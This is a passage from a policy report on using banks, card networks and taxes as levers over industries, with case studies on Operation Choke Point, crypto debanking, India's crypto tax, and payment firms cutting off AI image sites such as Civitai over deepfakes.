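But 13 of Baugh's 39 lenders, including the three largest, kept their payment access throughout. These survivors had mostly obeyed state law. Their median loan was $255, the legal maximum in California, while the median at the closed lenders was $500. The closed lenders generally lacked the state licences they needed. Any bank that took one on would have faced the same legal trouble, so when one bank dropped such a lender, the others had the same reason to refuse it. A bank that took on a gun dealer, by contrast,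 gained a legal customer with a good repayment record. The lenders that closed had made about a fifth of the loans in Baugh's data in the first half of 2013, so online payday lending continued, mostly through licensed firms.

The two studies therefore differ in both legal status and type of service, so they can't show which matters more. Sachdeva and colleagues recorded only loans, so a tobacco wholesaler could have lost its card processing without this appearing in their figures. But they found that profits held up, so such losses probably weren't common among firms of that size.

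A crypto case from 2023 helps distinguish the two explanations a little better. Signature Bank, which served many crypto companies, failed that March. Coinbase had kept money there, but it moved its dollar business to other banks and its customers noticed little. Binance.US, the American arm of the world's largest exchange, lost its dollar banking in June, days after the SEC sued it, and could not take dollar deposits again until February 2025. The data firm Kaiko estimated that Binance.US's share of trading on American exchanges fell from 22 percent in April to about 1 percent in late June, though the lawsuit alone would have driven away some customers. Both companies needed the same payment services, and the SEC sued both in the same week over similar claims, but it accused only Binance.US of mishandling customers' money. Payment access seems hard to replace mainly when every bank sees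 the same danger in the customer.

### The crypto letters of 2022 and 2023

Crypto executives call their treatment under President Biden "Operation Choke Point 2.0". In late 2025, Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee published a report with that title, accusing the bank regulators and the SEC of a coordinated attack on the industry.

Regulators made it much harder for banks to get involved in crypto. From late 2021, the OCC required national banks to get a written statement of non-objection before offering certain crypto services. In April 2022 the FDIC told its banks to report any current or planned crypto activity, and the Federal Reserve followed in August. In January 2023 the Fed said that issuing tokens on open networks was "highly likely to be inconsistent with safe and sound banking practices". None of these agencies wrote a rule prohibiting banks from having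 crypto customers, and in a joint statement that month they said banks were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any type of customer.

The most direct pressure came from the FDIC's "pause" letters, which asked about 24 banks to hold off on starting or expanding crypto business until the agency had reviewed their plans. The FDIC also sent dozens of questions, requested large numbers of documents and in some cases visited in person. Travis Hill, who took over the agency in 2025 and released the correspondence, said that banks went months without hearing back after they replied, and that the vast majority gave up.

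The letters are good evidence that the FDIC slowed banks' own entry into crypto, but weaker evidence that it ordered accounts closed. The committee's staff describe the letters as a way to force banks to stop serving crypto companies. In the passage they quote, however, the FDIC worries that customers will be confused about the bank's role in crypto transactions, mistake crypto products for deposits, and think that federal insurance covers those products. Those worries make sense when a bank plans to sell bitcoin to its own customers through its app, but have little to do with a bank that holds an exchange's payroll account.

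The evidence on closed accounts is thinner. The staff count at least 30 people and companies that lost banking services, citing a podcast interview with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who has invested heavily in crypto. Some individual cases are better documented. Nathan McCauley, who runs the crypto custody firm Anchorage Digital, told a Senate committee that his bank of two years gave him 30 days' notice in June 2023 because it was uncomfortable with his clients' crypto transactions. His testimony shows that a bank dropped a lawful client, but we don't know whether an examiner prompted it, and secrecy rules make that hard to find out.

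The timing gives some support to sceptics, who think the regulators were being cautious about banks rather than campaigning against crypto. The large exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Silvergate, a California bank that served mostly crypto companies, lost more than $8 billion of those customers' deposits in the last three months of that year and began winding itself down in March 2023, the same week Signature failed. The committee's staff reject the link between crypto and Signature's failure, citing New York's former financial regulator, Adrienne Harris, who testified that crypto customers withdrew no more than their share during the run. In its own review, the FDIC mostly blamed poor management but added that Signature had not understood how much it relied on crypto deposits.

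The dates are a problem for both accounts. The committee's own documents show that regulators spent most of 2022 drafting minimum standards for banks that wanted to take part in stablecoins, which would be odd if they had planned from the beginning to shut crypto out. But the FDIC had stopped work on joint crypto policy by May 2022, six months before FTX collapsed, so the collapse can't explain that decision.

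Caution also doesn't explain why the reviews never finished. The FDIC's inspector general criticised the letters in October 2023, well before the change of president, because the agency had set no deadline for answering the banks and had not defined what would end a review. A bank that doesn't know when it will get an answer will usually drop the project, even if every examiner acts in good faith. This is probably the most useful lesson of the letters for anyone designing a similar review for another industry.

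Some of the business that banks gave up went to crypto companies. In March 2022 the SEC's staff issued accounting guidance under which a company that kept coins for customers had to record them as a liability on its own balance sheet. This was especially costly for banks, which must hold capital in proportion to their balance sheets. When the SEC allowed bitcoin funds to list on stock exchanges in January 2024, eight of the first eleven chose Coinbase, a crypto exchange, to hold their coins instead of a bank, which federal examiners would visit regularly.

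### India and Nigeria closed every bank

If Choke Point failed because it covered too few banks, a government should do better by barring all banks at once from serving an industry. India and Nigeria both tried this.

On 6 April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, ordered every institution it regulates to stop serving anyone who dealt in virtual currencies, and gave them three months to end existing relationships. Owning and trading coins stayed legal, but exchanges could no longer take in rupees or pay them out. Zebpay, one of the largest, closed its Indian exchange in September 2018, and Koinex closed the following June.

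Other exchanges changed how their customers paid. In person-to-person trading, an exchange introduces a buyer to a seller and locks up the seller's coins. The buyer sends rupees from a personal bank account to the seller's, and the exchange releases the coins once the seller confirms that the money has arrived. The exchange never handles rupees, so it doesn't need a bank. The banks see one private person paying another. WazirX, an Indian exchange, launched such a service in July 2018, the month the central bank's deadline ran out.

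India's Supreme Court struck down the order on 4 March 2020. The judges accepted that the central bank had the power to act before any harm occurred. But they found the order disproportionate, because the central bank could not show that any institution under its supervision had suffered from dealing with exchanges, and because India had not banned the trading itself. This reasoning makes it harder to justify cutting an industry off from banks completely when the legislature is unwilling to ban it.

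Informal pressure proved harder to challenge than the written order. Some large Indian banks were still citing the dead order to customers in May 2021, until the central bank told them to stop. In April 2022 Coinbase opened in India and let customers pay through UPI, the country's instant payment system. It withdrew the option within days, and its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, blamed informal pressure from the Reserve Bank. An exchange can ask a judge to strike down a published order, but it has no way to appeal against a phone call. (Trading figures from that summer onwards also reflect India's new tax on crypto trades, so they reveal little about the banks.)

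The Central Bank of Nigeria went further on 5 February 2021, when it told banks to identify customers who traded crypto or ran exchanges and to close their accounts immediately. Trading continued, largely between individuals who sent each other naira through their ordinary accounts and described the payments as something else. Chainalysis, a company that tracks transactions on blockchains, estimated that Nigerians received $2.4 billion in crypto in May 2021, up from $684 million the previous December. Bitcoin's price roughly doubled between those months and many other coins rose faster, so higher prices explain much of the increase. Even after a generous allowance for that, the ban doesn't look effective. Chainalysis put the total for the year to June 2023 at $56.7 billion, 9 percent more than a year earlier.

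No one can calculate a leakage rate from these figures. Nigeria had high inflation and a falling currency, so people would have wanted dollar tokens with or without a bank ban, and there is no similar country for comparison. Many person-to-person trades also took place on exchanges' own books, so they don't appear in blockchain data.

The central bank lifted the ban on 22 December 2023 and allowed banks to open accounts for licensed crypto firms, though banks still couldn't trade crypto themselves. Two months later, with the naira falling fast, Nigeria blocked Binance's website and detained two of its executives. The central bank's governor, Olayemi Cardoso, complained that $26 billion had passed through Binance in Nigeria in a year from people the authorities could not adequately identify. Before 2021, a good part of that trade had gone through local exchanges with bank accounts. The ban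 had encouraged traders to leave those exchanges, which made supervision harder.

India and Nigeria also qualify Xu's explanation. Cutting exchanges off from all banks hurt them badly, far more than Choke Point had hurt gun dealers, but customers then turned to person-to-person trading, which used the same banks without their knowledge. This worked because a crypto purchase is small and can pass for a payment to a friend. A company could not disguise a $500 million loan that way.

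### Washington turns the lever round

President Trump signed Executive Order 14331, "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans", on 7 August 2025. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Federal Reserve Requests Comments on Proposal to Remove Reputation Risk* (2026), the order directs bank regulators to adopt policies that keep institutions from limiting access to banking because of reputation risk. It also told regulators to find and penalise banks that had dropped customers for political or religious reasons. In December 2025 the OCC published early findings on the nine largest national banks, which it accused of restricting services to industries such as coal, firearms, tobacco and crypto. By then, officials were pressing banks to keep customers, using many of the same powers that other officials had used to press banks to drop them.

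The OCC and the FDIC turned the policy into a regulation, which took effect on 9 June 2026. Their staff may no longer criticise or penalise a bank on grounds of reputation risk (Federal Register, 2026). They also may not encourage a bank to close an account because of a customer's political or religious views, or solely because the customer is in a lawful but politically disfavoured business. A separate clause prohibits any supervisory action designed to discourage lawful business for political reasons. The drafters tried to cover every kind of supervisory pressure that led to closed accounts. Goodwin's *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk* (2026) lists spoken feedback, negative examination reports, memoranda of understanding, downgrades and refused applications among the actions that count as adverse.

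The agencies had some evidence for dropping the category. When the OCC checked its old ratings against later bank failures, adding the reputation score to the ordinary financial scores did not improve predictions. Opponents of the rule pointed to the bank runs of spring 2023 as proof that reputation matters. The agencies replied that depositors had fled because they doubted the banks' finances, which examiners may still question. The agencies were less convincing on whether supervisors had caused debanking. When several commenters said they had offered too little proof of it, they answered that the potential for misuse was reason enough. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, said more bluntly in *Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026) that regulators and banks had too often used reputation risk as a "pretext".

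The rule has gaps, though. Examiners may still raise credit, market and operational risk, and the agencies count cybersecurity and illicit finance as operational risk. Examiners may not use these as a cover for reputation risk, but examinations are confidential, and a bank that suspects a pretext would have to accuse its own supervisor. Most of the FDIC's reasons in the quoted pause letter concerned customer confusion and deposit insurance, so a similar letter might well be lawful today. The rule also binds only the two agencies, so banks can still choose to drop customers, and state regulators can still do what New York did to payday lenders in 2013.

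The Federal Reserve, which supervises bank holding companies and many state banks, has been slower to adopt a regulation. It had already told its examiners to stop using reputation risk, and in February it proposed making that binding in *Following earlier actions to remove reputation risk from its supervision of banks* (2026). After the other two agencies had finished their regulations, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke noted that the Fed still had not finished its own. On 2 June all three agencies removed the term from several documents they had issued jointly. Fed examiners have stopped using reputation risk as a matter of policy, but a policy is easier to reverse than a regulation.

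A regulation isn't hard to reverse either. The OCC and the FDIC proposed theirs on 30 October 2025, and it took effect a little over seven months later. A president who takes office in January 2029 could appoint new agency heads who undo it within a year or so, unless Congress has written it into a statute by then.

### What remains of the lever for AI

Suppose officials wanted banks to stop dealing with an AI developer whose conduct they considered reckless. The rule would bar an OCC or FDIC examiner from suggesting this on the basis of the developer's bad reputation or the officials' political disapproval of a lawful business. If officials had evidence of fraud or sanctions evasion, they could act on it, as they could with any company.

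Pressing banks would also be a weak way to influence AI, since much of the money for data centres comes from elsewhere. Morgan Stanley analysts estimated in July 2025 that the world would spend about $2.9 trillion on data centres through 2028, with about $1.4 trillion coming from the cash flow of the large cloud companies and another $800 billion from private credit, meaning funds that lend investors' money directly to companies. Amazon told shareholders in February 2026 to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year. Oracle, which has less cash, announced the same month that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion in 2026 by selling shares and bonds. Meta set up a venture for its Louisiana site in October 2025 that belongs mostly to funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl. The venture paid for the roughly $27 billion project largely with bonds sold to investors such as PIMCO.

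Banks matter more during construction. JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG led a group that arranged $38 billion of loans in 2025 for two sites that the developer Vantage is building for Oracle. Banks usually sell part of such loans, but they must first be willing to make them, and few other lenders can commit that much money at once.

Sachdeva and colleagues' results suggest which AI companies would be hurt if supervisors pressed banks to cut data-centre lending. In their data, large profitable firms lost nothing, while small firms with heavy debts lost credit they could not replace. In AI, the closest match to the first group is a company like Amazon or Microsoft. The second group looks more like the newer cloud companies that borrow against their chips to buy more chips. Pressure on banks would then slow the newer cloud companies and leave the cash-rich ones with a larger share of the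 world's computing power, which a government worried about a few companies controlling AI might not want. The comparison is loose, since Choke Point took place in calm credit markets and even the weaker AI companies borrow far more than any firm in that study. A lender of billions may also be harder to replace than a lender of $5 million.

Supervisors do have a lawful reason to examine data-centre loans, because a bank with too many of them could be in trouble if demand for computing falls short. They may tell a bank to hold more capital against these loans, or to make fewer of them, as long as the reason is the risk of default. They may also be able to influence private credit funds, which borrow from banks. Campbell (2026), in *Lawmakers press bank regulators on private credit risks*, reports that members of the House Financial Services Committee questioned regulators about that lending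 on 4 June. If examiners made banks more careful about it, the funds would have less to lend to data-centre builders, among others. But the funds also raise money from insurers and pension schemes, which bank examiners do not supervise. A squeeze on credit would also affect careful and reckless AI developers alike, since both need data centres.

Examining banks' own purchases of AI is a more precise tool than pressing banks to drop an industry. Operational risk is still a proper subject for examination, so examiners can ask how a bank's AI supplier protects customer data, what the bank will do if the service fails, and whether anyone has tested the system against attack. Developers that want banks as customers will have to supply the answers. This is ordinary bank supervision and doesn't require examiners to disfavour an industry or keep a hidden list. It can improve what developers sell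 to banks, but it gives examiners no say over the models developers train for everyone else.

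## Cutting AI services off from card payments

A website that loses the ability to take card payments has fewer alternatives than a borrower dropped by one bank, who can try another, because Visa and Mastercard write the rules for almost every bank that handles online card sales outside China. Since 2025, several image-generating services have lost the ability to take card payments or changed their content to keep it, without the need for an AI statute.

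### Who can refuse a card payment

When someone buys an online subscription by card, four companies handle the payment, and each of them can refuse it:

- The buyer's bank issued the card and can decline the charge.
- The network, usually Visa or Mastercard, carries the request between banks and writes rules that member banks must follow.
- The merchant's bank, or acquirer, collects the money for the website and answers to the network for what the website sells.
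- The processor, such as Stripe, runs the checkout page and signs up websites under a contract with an acquirer.

Card networks seldom deal with a website directly. If a network finds forbidden sales, it fines the acquirer, which recovers the money from the processor, which recovers it from the website. The lawyers Phillips, Hardy and colleagues (2026) point out in *FTC Issues "Debanking" Warning Letters to Payment Industry* that processors may not have a bank's legal duty to keep criminals out of the financial system, but their contracts give them much the same responsibilities and liability. Mastercard also keeps a list of merchants that acquirers have dropped for serious breaches. Other acquirers check it before taking on a customer, and an entry lasts five years.

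Each company in the payment chain has a reason to ban more than the company above it, because serving a small website earns little and could lead to a large fine. The card networks allow legal pornography on sites that check the age and consent of everyone shown. Stripe bans pornography, and in January 2024 it extended the ban to AI-generated material. Stripe enforced its rules unevenly. According to 404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes*, it dropped a gift-list site that allowed no nudity while still processing payments for Civitai, where users were making millions of pornographic images.

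Networks also worry about lawsuits. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub in December 2020, after a *New York Times* column about videos of child abuse on the site. In July 2026, a federal judge ruled that Visa must still face claims that it profited from such material on Pornhub and its sister sites (McGrady 2026, in *Court*).

### Civitai loses its cards

Civitai is an American website where people share AI image models, most of them small add-ons that teach a general image generator one style, character or face. It had about 3 million registered users in November 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). It sells memberships and an on-site currency called Buzz, which users spend to make images or commission work from each other. The study covers 4,847 of these commissions, posted between October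 2023 and January 2025. It classes 43 percent as not safe for work, based on their sample images, and 323 were for depictions of identifiable real people.

Civitai banned pornography of real people but allowed AI models that reproduced their faces. Emanuel Maiberg, a journalist at the technology site 404 Media, had reported since 2023 that users downloaded those models, combined them with pornographic ones and made the banned images on their own computers.

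In January 2025 payment processors told Civitai to remove all adult content or lose its payments, according to the company's October message to users (Civitai, 2025). On 23 April the company tried a smaller concession. It banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, and stopped people from earning money on content that showed real people (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). This did not satisfy the processor. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) warned users that cards would stop working that Friday, and the processor ended its service a day early.

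Civitai made its largest concession on the day it lost card payments. It announced it would remove every model and image of a real person, including innocent ones, and described this as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" (Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025)). The payment industry still had leverage after the cut-off because Civitai wanted a new processor. Civitai also gave as reasons the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed three days earlier.

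Civitai sold annual memberships before the deadline and then turned to cryptocurrency, gift cards and bank transfers, which replaced only part of the lost business. The number of people buying Buzz fell 53 percent, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Some buyers probably left because of the content bans, and there is no comparison group to separate that effect from the loss of card payments. Civitai also published these figures itself, to explain an unpopular change. Even so, a site with so many committed users should have kept more than half its buyers if crypto were an easy substitute for cards.

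The unpopular change came in October 2025, when Civitai opened a separate site without adult content, Civitai Green, where customers could pay by card through Stripe. The original site kept its adult content but did not take cards. A year later the company had gone further. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) show it screening listings on its main address, civitai.com, for mature content, while allowing that content on a second address, civitai.red. The processors had demanded that Civitai delete its adult content, but Civitai eventually moved it to a different address instead.

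### Where the models went

Many Civitai users moved their models to Tensor.Art, a rival with a button for importing them. In July 2025 Tensor.Art disabled the button and restricted pornography and depictions of celebrities, citing mandatory requirements from card organisations and regulators (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025)). It called the restrictions temporary. During Operation Choke Point, a gun dealer could move from a bank under pressure to one that officials had left alone. But Tensor.Art depended on the same card networks as Civitai, so the restrictions reached it within two months.

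The card networks have no such leverage over a site that charges nothing. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) counted, across eight sites, 23,947 image models whose makers openly advertised them for uses that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. The day after Civitai's April rules, an archive with no published content policy copied Civitai models in bulk. When the researchers checked, 997 models that Civitai had removed were still available through the archive.

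The study also found that the number of new models of this kind on Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May. This is weak evidence that the bans failed, because about three quarters of the models in the study were for sexual content, most of which Civitai still allowed, and only 935 depicted real people.

The figures for models of real people are rougher. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports a survey of 221,304 Civitai models, of which 33,804 copied the likeness of a real person. It also cites an estimate that about 5,000 such models moved to Hugging Face, a general hosting site for AI models, after the ban. This implies leakage of about 15 percent, but the true figure must be higher because the estimate leaves out private copies and other websites. A count of models is also a poor measure of harm, because thousands of people can use one popular model.

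People who made these images noticed the ban. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, quoted a prolific creator who complained about the missing models and a volunteer who said many thousands could no longer be backed up. He expected the disruption to be temporary because the models' makers could upload them elsewhere.

Free archives depend on other companies too. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's files to Hugging Face, where just 424 accounts had uploaded them. Card networks can't block a free download, but Hugging Face can delete the file.

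### What officials may ask of a payment firm

On 22 August 2025, attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple about sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent. The National Association of Attorneys General counted 47 signatories from both parties. The State Attorneys General (2025) asked how the companies find and cut off sellers of deepfake tools, and asked them to commit to doing more. They welcomed the steps some payment firms had already taken, citing Civitai's loss of its processor as an example in a footnote.

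Five of the six firms did not immediately reply to questions from the trade publication Payments Dive. Mastercard, the sixth, described its existing policy, saying it had "zero tolerance for unlawful activity" and investigated specific cases when it learned of them.

The attorneys general set no deadline and threatened no penalty, and they began by saying they respected the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government. Visa may refuse a legal website's business for almost any reason, because the amendment does not bind private companies. But an official may not use Visa to suppress speech that the government could not suppress itself. Two court cases help show when an official's pressure on a company becomes unlawful.

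Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to close the adult section of Backpage, a classified-advertising site that sex traffickers used. After suing a similar site, Craigslist, and losing, he wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official letterhead, demanding that they stop serving Backpage and citing the federal money-laundering law. Both companies withdrew within days. In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), a federal appeals court ordered Dart to stop. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that Dart was free to criticise Backpage, but that a sheriff who hints at prosecution is making a threat, even if he has no power to carry it out.

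Backpage's victory did not restore its card payments. The order bound Dart but not the card companies, which stayed away. Backpage took bitcoin and cheques instead and operated until federal agents seized it in 2018. A court can therefore rule that an official used this lever illegally without undoing the effect.

The Supreme Court took up the same issue in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of telling insurers that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with the group. She had also urged banks and insurers to consider the reputational risk of serving gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described unconstitutional coercion. They treated four factors that lower courts had been weighing as useful guides: the official's wording and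 tone, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether it mentioned consequences for refusing. In 2025 an appeals court nevertheless held that Vullo was immune from the lawsuit because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

By those standards the attorneys general were probably persuading rather than coercing. Their strongest language was a warning against being "complicit". State consumer-protection laws give them some power over payment firms, but they did not invoke it. Their position is also stronger because they were targeting sexual deepfakes, and publishing these without the consent of the people depicted is now a federal crime. A similar letter about a chatbot whose political answers officials dislike would be much riskier. If officials asked payment firms to drop a developer for skipping safety tests, the developer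 would struggle to rely on these cases unless it could show that the officials were punishing its speech.

### Grok keeps its cards

A much larger test came four months after the letter. In late December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its chatbot Grok an image-editing tool on X, Musk's social network, and users found it would undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of 20,000 Grok images and estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 such images in eleven days (The Verge's *Payment processors were against CSAM until Grok started making it*). A letter to Musk from Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) cites an estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or more than 8,000 an hour. Five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 an hour in a 24-hour count on 5 and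 6 January, according to Fortune (2026). The two figures cover different days and may define such images differently, but that would not explain a gap of this size.

Musk limited the tool to paying users of X instead of switching it off, as Lawfare noted. From then on, X was taking subscription money from the people who made these images. That should have concerned the companies that processed the payments, but no card network or processor publicly cut X off.

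Officials mostly pressed other companies. Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores (Reuters, *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app*, 2026). On 23 January, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI*, 2026). Musk's companies took weeks to bring the flood of deepfakes under control. In June, Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK (*Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that it had misled consumers about the safety of its products (Dupré, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, 2026).

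Size probably explains only part of the difference. Civitai had fewer than 30,000 paying customers in a month, so a processor lost little by dropping it, while X has hundreds of millions of users and an owner who could fight back in court and in Washington. But Pornhub was one of the world's most visited websites when Visa and Mastercard cut it off. Pornhub sold pornography, so a payment firm could apply a rule for that category of business. On X, the offending tool was one feature of a social network that also sells advertising and ordinary subscriptions, and a processor could not refuse payment for that feature without refusing the rest.

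The payment firms may also have pressed X in private, or judged that X's changes made action unnecessary. One case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Still, an official who relies on payment firms to police sexual deepfakes should expect them to act against specialised sites sooner than against a large company with many products.

### A federal warning against refusing customers

On 26 March 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to the heads of Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe. The FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, said he was concerned by reports that financial companies had denied people service because of their political or religious views. He warned that refusing customers in a way that contradicts a company's own terms, or customers' reasonable expectations, could break the law and lead to an investigation.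 As Phillips and colleagues explain, he also told the two card networks not to ignore member banks that did this, and told all four companies that dropping customers to please a foreign government could be illegal. That last warning could matter for AI if, for example, a European regulator asked Visa to stop payments to an American chatbot that broke European rules.

The legal theory is fairly narrow, because a charge of deception requires a mismatch between what a company promised and what it did. Stripe's terms promise not to discriminate by political viewpoint, and Ferguson quoted that promise to the company. But Stripe also openly bans AI-generated pornography, so dropping a site like Civitai would be consistent with its terms. Sellers of tools for undressing people have an even weaker claim to protection.

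The warning may still make payment firms hesitate to cut off lawful AI services. Ferguson quoted President Trump's August 2025 order on debanking, which covers "lawful business activities" as well as beliefs, and federal bank supervisors have named adult entertainment among the industries that large banks wrongly restricted. A payment firm that dropped a tool for making satirical videos of politicians could face a complaint about political bias, but if it kept the tool, it could hear from a state attorney general if users made pornography with it.

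Ferguson's letters had more features of coercion than the attorneys general's letter did, because his agency has authority over the recipients and he warned of a possible investigation. But the Dart and Vullo rulings concerned alleged efforts to silence someone, while Ferguson wanted companies to keep serving people, so those rulings would give a payment firm little help against him.

### Could it reach a frontier developer?

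Card payments matter most to companies that sell to the public. If Visa and Mastercard both refused to serve Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, it would lose individual subscribers and many small software firms but keep most of its income. Anthropic said in 2025 that business customers brought in about 80 percent of its revenue. Large customers pay invoices by bank transfer, or buy the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud and pay on their cloud bill.

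Losing card payments would hurt OpenAI more. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in October 2024 that about three quarters of its revenue came from consumer subscriptions. The business share has grown since, but the loss would still do serious harm. SpaceX is also building up its business sales. In October 2026 it launched a programme with 130 technology partners to help companies deploy Grok (PYMNTS's *SpaceX Enlists 130 Tech Leaders to Help Businesses Deploy Grok AI* (2026)).

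The effect of a refusal also depends on whether it comes from the card networks or the payment processor. Higgsfield, which sells AI video tools, reached annualised sales of more than $200 million within nine months of launching on Stripe (Stripe's *Higgsfield AI exceeds $200M run rate in 9 months*). It accepts cards, WeChat Pay, Brazil's instant-transfer system Pix, and stablecoins. If the card networks refused Higgsfield, its customers could switch to the other methods. If Stripe refused, every method would stop working until the company found another processor.

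Stripe has little reason to cut off its larger AI customers. It advertises their growth, and in September 2025 OpenAI launched a checkout inside ChatGPT that it had built with Stripe. Officials who wanted Stripe to drop a leading developer would have to force it, and they mostly lack the legal power to do so.

Even if card networks refused all payments to a developer, it might still be able to train models, because investors and cloud partners pay for much of that work. Cutting off card payments is better suited to harms that paying customers cause with a finished product, such as sexual deepfakes or voice cloning for fraud.

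The card networks might achieve more by changing their rules than by cutting companies off. In 2021 Mastercard began requiring acquirers to ensure that adult websites verified the age and identity of the people shown and reviewed material before publishing it. It could similarly require, for example, that any service selling image generators block sexual images of real people. Such a rule would apply to X as well as to Civitai, and a service could comply without losing its lawful customers. It is unclear whether an acquirer would enforce the rule against X.

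## Taxing crypto trades and taxing computing

A government can tax an activity without deciding whether it wants the activity to exist. India has done this with crypto since 2022. It still has no law on crypto trading, and in September 2026 its finance ministry told a parliamentary committee that it opposed regulating the trade, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre opposes cryptocurrency regulation over investor risks* (2026). But India taxes crypto much more heavily than shares, and its experience shows what a tax does when people can easily trade elsewhere.

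### How India taxes a sale

India's government announced the tax on 1 February 2022, and it took effect on 1 April. Anyone who sells a coin at a profit owes 30 percent of the profit, plus a 4 percent levy on the tax. The seller may subtract what the coin cost, but not losses on other coins. Someone who makes 20,000 rupees on bitcoin and loses 20,000 on ether therefore owes 6,240 rupees despite having no net profit.

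Since 1 July 2022, the buyer has also had to hold back 1 percent of the sale price and send it to the tax department. Indian exchanges usually do this for trades on their platforms. The rule applies once a person's sales in a year pass 10,000 rupees (about $120), or 50,000 rupees in some cases. As with income tax taken out of wages, the seller counts the money against the year's tax bill and gets any excess back after filing a return.

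Waiting for that refund is a serious problem for people who trade often. Suppose a trader puts 100,000 rupees into a coin, sells it for the same price, and repeats with the money left. Each sale leaves 99 percent of the money available, so n sales leave 0.99ⁿ of it. The trader has about 60,500 rupees to trade with after 50 sales and about 36,600 after 100. The tax department then holds the other 63,400 and can take up to 18 months to refund it, although the trader made no profit and owes nothing.

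Gautam and Sharma (2024), in *Taxes And Takedowns*, apply this to a market-maker, a trader who offers to buy and sell all day and earns the small gap between the two prices. Their market-maker starts with a million rupees, makes 100 purchases and 100 sales a month, and earns 0.1 percent on each round trip. They calculate that the tax locks up about 90 percent of the money in the first month. That figure is too high, because they deduct 1 percent of a full-sized sale every time, even though the trader has less to sell after each one. If the trades shrink along with the money, the tax locks up about 60 percent, which a market-maker still could not sustain for long.

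### The fall on Indian exchanges

Most of the research on the tax comes from the Esya Centre, a technology think tank in New Delhi where Gautam and Sharma work. In their report, they thank the Bharat Web3 Association, an industry body, for its data and recommend cutting the tax from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, as the industry wants. The report's trading volumes are still useful because they cover nine large foreign exchanges as well as three Indian ones. The table sets each group's volume in January 2022 at 100, and the last column divides the Indian figure by the foreign one.

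| Period | Indian exchanges | Foreign exchanges | Indian relative to foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 Dec 2021 – Jan 2022, before the announcement | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Feb – Mar 2022, after the announcement | 110 | 63 | 175 |
| Apr – Jun 2022, 30 percent tax in force | 35 | 26 | 137 |
| Jul 2022 – Jan 2023, 1 percent withholding added | 8 | 21 | 38 |
| Feb – 27 Dec 2023 | 5 | 9 | 52 |
| 28 Dec 2023 – 11 Jan 2024, blocking announced | 11 | 20 | 58 |
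| 12 Jan – 18 Mar 2024, blocking in force | 12 | 17 | 71 |

Gautam and Sharma say that Indian exchanges lost almost 92 percent of their volume to foreign ones after the withholding began. But volume on the foreign exchanges fell by 79 percent over the same months because the whole crypto market had crashed, so Indian exchanges would probably have lost most of that volume even without the withholding.

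The last column gives a better idea of what the tax did. Indian exchanges held up better than foreign ones until July 2022, perhaps because people rushed to sell before the 30 percent rate began. These figures show no sign that the tax on profits drove trading away. Indian exchanges' relative position fell from 137 to 38, or by about 70 percent, when the 1 percent withholding began.

Other events that summer account for part of that drop. Binance, the largest foreign exchange, stopped charging fees on bitcoin trades in July 2022, which raised its volume until it brought most fees back the following March. In August, India's financial crime agency froze the bank balances of WazirX, one of the three Indian exchanges. Still, the timing fits how the two taxes work, since the withholding takes most from whoever trades most, while a tax on profits takes nothing from a trader who breaks even.

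Customers who stayed on Indian exchanges also got worse prices. Gautam and Sharma put the average gap between buying and selling prices at 1.94 percent on Indian exchanges and 0.09 percent on foreign ones. Someone who bought 10,000 rupees of crypto and sold it at once would lose about 194 rupees on an Indian exchange and 9 on a foreign one. Their report has no figures from before the tax, so some of this gap may predate it.

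### Where the estimates of lost tax come from

The industry's main argument is that the tax costs the government money. According to Forkast, an early study estimated that $3.85 billion of trading moved abroad between February and October 2022. Later estimates are much larger. *Impact Assessment of Tax Deducted at Source* (Gautam, 2023) estimated that Indians traded about $40 billion on foreign exchanges between July 2022 and early October 2023, more than 90 percent of their trading, and that the government failed to collect about $400 million in withholding. It also estimated that three to five million users had moved to foreign exchanges.

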